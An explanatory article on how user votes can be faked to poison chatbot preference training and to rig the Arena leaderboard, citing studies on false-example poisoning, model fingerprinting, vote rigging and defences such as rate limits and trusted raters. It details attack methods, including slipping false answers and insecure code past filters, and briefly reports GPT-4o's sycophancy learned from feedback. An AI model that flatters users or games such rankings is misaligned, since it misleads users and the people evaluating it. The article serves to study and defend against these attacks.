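False votes can influence a model even when ordinary votes far outnumber them, so a company with millions of votes can't assume that a few hundred false ones will have no effect. Hillel and colleagues tested this by varying the numbers of false and ordinary examples in the financial news experiment. A hundred false examples had a statistically significant effect. Even with 10,000 ordinary examples for every hundred false ones, the model chose the false news in 73% of multiple-choice tests.

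They conclude that success depends mainly on the number of false examples, not their share, and cite a 2025 study by Souly, Rando and colleagues that reached the same conclusion about malicious examples in training data. The likely reason is that the false examples all push the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ones concern other subjects and don't push it back.

In a post's average rating, by contrast, every honest vote dilutes the false ones. But the experiment diluted false votes only with feedback from a general dataset, which presumably contained nothing about the invented news. Honest votes on the same question might well cancel false ones. For example, if 10,000 people had upvoted correct answers about the stock market, 100 false votes would probably have mattered less.

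Obscure subjects would then be the most exposed, because few honest users vote on them. But the attacker would still have to create a clear preference, and 5,000 false examples mostly failed to do that with open questions.

### How far this applies to commercial chatbots

Hillel and colleagues used GPT-5 only to check that the prompts worked, and did not train a commercial chatbot in these experiments. They acknowledge that they couldn't evaluate safeguards that companies may have. They contacted the major providers about the attack.

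An attacker could easily collect enough false answers to upvote. At GPT-5's rate of 43%, getting 200 false answers would take about 465 prompts, which one person could enter by hand in a few days.

The votes would then have to get through filtering. In the experiments on facts, the prompts supplied both answers and the model repeated one of them. Honest users rarely ask for this, so a company could discard votes on answers that mostly copy text from the prompt. Varying the prompts' wording improved the attack by only about 2.5 percentage points on open questions, but could help the prompts get past a simple filter. The insecure code would be harder to filter out this way because the model writes most of the program. A company could instead scan upvoted code for known security flaws before training on it.

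Commercial training also combines votes with other rewards. At Meta, false hearts would affect the chatbot only if they changed the predictions of the model that scores its answers, and the chatbot would still get separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Hillel and colleagues didn't test such a system. A safety reward might penalize dangerous code, but it would be unlikely to penalize a harmless-looking falsehood about a product.

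The paper cites OpenAI's April 2025 account of sycophancy, or excessive flattery, in GPT-4o as an example of harm from user feedback. The sycophancy was a failure of ordinary training rather than an attack, much like the goodbyes that Meta's chatbot learned from users' genuine heart reactions.

### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Votes can also influence models through public rankings. The best-known ranking site is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one before the site reveals the models' names. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that companies use the rankings to market their models. People also bet on which model will come first, so someone could profit from a false ranking without owning a model.

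Developers have an incentive to train models to win these votes. In April 2025, Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 that it had customised for human preference, according to a statement from the site that Willison (2025) reproduces. The site said Meta should have made this clearer and added the publicly available version to the ranking. Even without false votes, the ranking could mislead people about the model available to download.

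The site calculates scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. On the site's scale, a model with a lead of *d* points should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their comparisons. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time and a lead of ten points 51.4%. Models with nearly equal scores are therefore easy to reorder. The Decoder reports a study by researchers at MIT and IBM Research in which removing 0.003% of the ratings was enough to displace the top model. The researchers looked for the votes whose removal would matter most, so this is a worst case and not what a few random errors would do.

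### Recognising a model in order to vote for it

Because the models are anonymous, someone who wants to promote one has to recognise its answers first. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found this easy. They could identify a model or its developer more than 90% of the time by asking it who it was, but the site already discarded votes when an answer revealed a name. They therefore trained a simple program to tell models apart by the words in their answers. With well-chosen prompts, it recognised most of the 22 models tested with more than 95% accuracy.

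They then simulated an attack on a copy of the ranking, using 1.7 million past votes. The attacker votes only when the program recognises the target. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Change in rank | False votes | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
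| Llama 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs far more prompts than votes because the site picks the models at random. With 129 models, each appears in only about one comparison in 65. Models that already had more votes were also usually harder to move. Gemini had 20,071 votes, so 696 false votes equaled only 3.5% of that number.

Huang and colleagues estimate that the attack would cost about $440 if the site had no defences, almost all of it for training the program that recognises models. If the site accepted each prompt only once, the attacker would have to prepare a new one for every comparison, at about $2.20 each. Getting Gemini to first place would then cost about $99,000. This defence would not stop a company promoting its own model, because the company could recognise the answers from its own logs or hide a watermark in them.

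### Votes on other models

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to use comparisons that don't include the promoted model, which Huang and colleagues' attacker skips. In the Bradley-Terry model, every score depends on the others. Suppose Dana wants to promote model A, which is just behind model B and often beats model C. If she sees B and C together, she votes for C. This lowers B's score and raises C's, which makes A's earlier wins against C count for more.

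In a simulation where the attacker knew the model names and cast 20,000 rigged votes, this method moved the target up about ten places, compared with about four when the attacker voted only on comparisons that included the target. The target still rose five or six places when the attacker voted only on comparisons without it. Adding up to 100,000 honest votes hardly reduced these gains. In some cases, a few hundred rigged votes improved a model's rank.

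Dana now has to recognise every model instead of just one. The researchers trained a program to distinguish 25 models, and it was right about 79% of the time on new prompts. On two sets of 180 real answers from the site by three models, it correctly identified 167 in one set and 161 in the other.

They tested three defences:

- Suspending users who cast the same vote many times in a row removed about 80% of the gain for an attacker who always abstained when the target was missing. An attacker can avoid this by voting at random in those comparisons.
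- A statistical test looked for people whose votes differed from those of normal users. It detected one version of the attack, but when the attacker cast about 20% of votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20% and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. A second version was difficult to detect even without this adjustment.
- Discarding votes for a model that should lose more than 70% of the time reduced the gain from about ten places to six or seven.

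The third defence can also distort honest results. If one model really beats another 75% of the time, the filter discards every vote for the weaker one, so the stronger one appears to win every time. The filter would make it hard for a model that had improved since its first votes to rise in the ranking.

Huang and colleagues tested a similar way of detecting suspicious users and found the same weakness. An attacker can look up the public ranking and vote for the higher-ranked model whenever the target is missing. The researchers suggest publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone who copies them makes recognisable mistakes. Larger alterations catch more attackers but make the published ranking less accurate.

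### Manipulating the ranking with honest votes

Manipulators can sometimes raise a model's rank without casting false votes. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on about 100,000 votes from the site, covering 55 models. In one attack, the manipulator asks questions only in a language the target model handles well, then votes honestly for the better answer. Up to 10,000 such votes moved one model from 33rd to 18th place with prompts in Hungarian and another from 38th to 23rd with prompts in Croatian. Choosing prompts by features such as creativity or mathematics worked almost as well and would be harder to notice than a sudden increase in Hungarian.

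In another attack, a developer submits copies of a model that usually loses to the target but beats the target's rivals, which adds to the target's wins and the rivals' losses. Ten copies moved one model from 19th to 4th place, though most models gained between one and seven places. Combined with selected prompts, this method moved one model up 45 places.

Developers can also benefit from testing many versions in private and publishing the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and chance typically shifts each score by 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points above the true value. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena argues that this advantage disappears quickly as new votes come in, and says that all developers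 are allowed to test several versions.

Identity checks would not prevent any of this. Even if every voter were a real person with one account and an honest opinion, the ranking could still be misleading because someone else chose the questions or the competitors.

### Larger rankings and fewer opportunities

Unlike in Hillel and colleagues' experiment, the share of false votes matters here. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes, prompts or copies needed to manipulate a ranking grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. In their data, fewer than 2,000 strategic votes, or 2% of the total, could move many models up two or three places. The site's main text ranking now has more than five million votes, so the same share would be up to 100,000 votes. Its code and search rankings are easier targets because they have only about as many votes as the study's dataset.

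All of these attacks on the ranking were simulations on past votes. In January 2025, the site told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempts at manipulation. This is only weak evidence that nobody had tried, since successful attackers would try to vote like everybody else.

### What the site has changed

Before Huang and colleagues contacted it in August 2024, the site limited how often people could vote and had tools to detect bots and suspicious users. It then began adding logins and Google's reCAPTCHA. In a policy updated in September 2025, LMArena (2025) promised a public log of all changes to its methods.

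According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into comparisons in March 2026 and has counted the resulting votes since 12 May. An attacker therefore has to outweigh more honest votes. But users can skip these comparisons. Fleisig and colleagues recommend limiting how many comparisons a person can view without voting, because skipping lets attackers save their votes for the target.

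The new votes also had two biases. People favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. The site estimated both effects and corrected the scores. It could do this because it knew where each answer had appeared and which company had made each model, but it has no record of which votes were rigged.

In June 2026 the site opened a separate ranking for AI agents, which uses signals such as whether people download the files an agent produces or ask it to try again. These signals may measure usefulness better than votes, but a program could download files as easily as it could vote. Since October, one measure in this ranking has used a language model to judge whether an agent's commands failed. Extra votes can't directly change that judgement, although users still choose the tasks.

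The log's entries from May to October 2026 don't mention removing manipulated votes. The site may have found none, or it may keep such removals private because announcing them would show attackers what it can detect.

### Limits on each voter

A limit per account makes the attack on a ranking slower and more expensive. If Dana needs 45,000 prompts and each account can send 50 a day, she could send them in 30 days with 30 accounts. If accounts are free, she only has to organise them, so the site also needs logins or identity checks that make new accounts harder to get. Huang and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently once they have to log in, which could change the results even if nobody cheats.

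The same limit is less effective for training data because the attacker needs fewer votes. If a company used at most five votes per person, 200 false votes would take 40 accounts. If it counted only votes from subscribers who pay $20 a month, the accounts would cost $800, but the model would no longer learn from people who use the free version.

A company could also limit the influence of each subject, for example by using no more than 20 votes about any one product in a round of training. This addresses the weakness Hillel and colleagues found more directly, since adding votes on other subjects did little to reduce the effect. Someone could still supply all 20 votes on a product that nobody else had asked about, and the company would need a reliable way to sort votes by subject.

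For rankings, Fleisig and colleagues similarly suggest grouping the prompts and giving each group equal weight. This would stop a flood of Hungarian prompts from dominating the total, but it could also give small groups too much influence. If the site had 40 groups and one contained only 20 honest votes, 21 false votes could control a fortieth of the final score. The site would have to merge small groups or give them less weight until they had enough votes.

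They also tested a formula that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. The largest gain from submitting copies fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. The formula therefore prevents the most extreme gains but does not make the ranking harder to manipulate in general.

### Checking votes against trusted raters

A company can pay people it knows to check some of the upvoted answers. How many they need to check depends on the share of false votes, even if the harm depends on their number. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false vote in a random sample, reviewers would have to check:

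| False votes | All votes | Answers to check |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2,000 | About 30 |
| 100 | 10,100 | About 300 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | About 30,000 |

Random checks become less practical as a service grows. It would make more sense to group the votes by subject and first check subjects where a few new accounts supplied most of the upvotes. An attacker could respond by using older accounts and mixing in ordinary votes, but that takes more work than writing a few hundred prompts.

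The company could also give new voters little weight and increase it when their votes agree with the trusted raters, as in the influence limiter. This would have the same weakness as the limiter, because Dana could earn weight on easy questions and then misuse it on an obscure one.

Paid raters may not share the tastes of the people who use the model. Huang and colleagues cite research in which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, rated computer-written text very differently from school teachers. This difference matters most for tone and style, where public votes are useful because there is no single right answer. For facts and security flaws, a company can check the answer itself instead of relying on votes.
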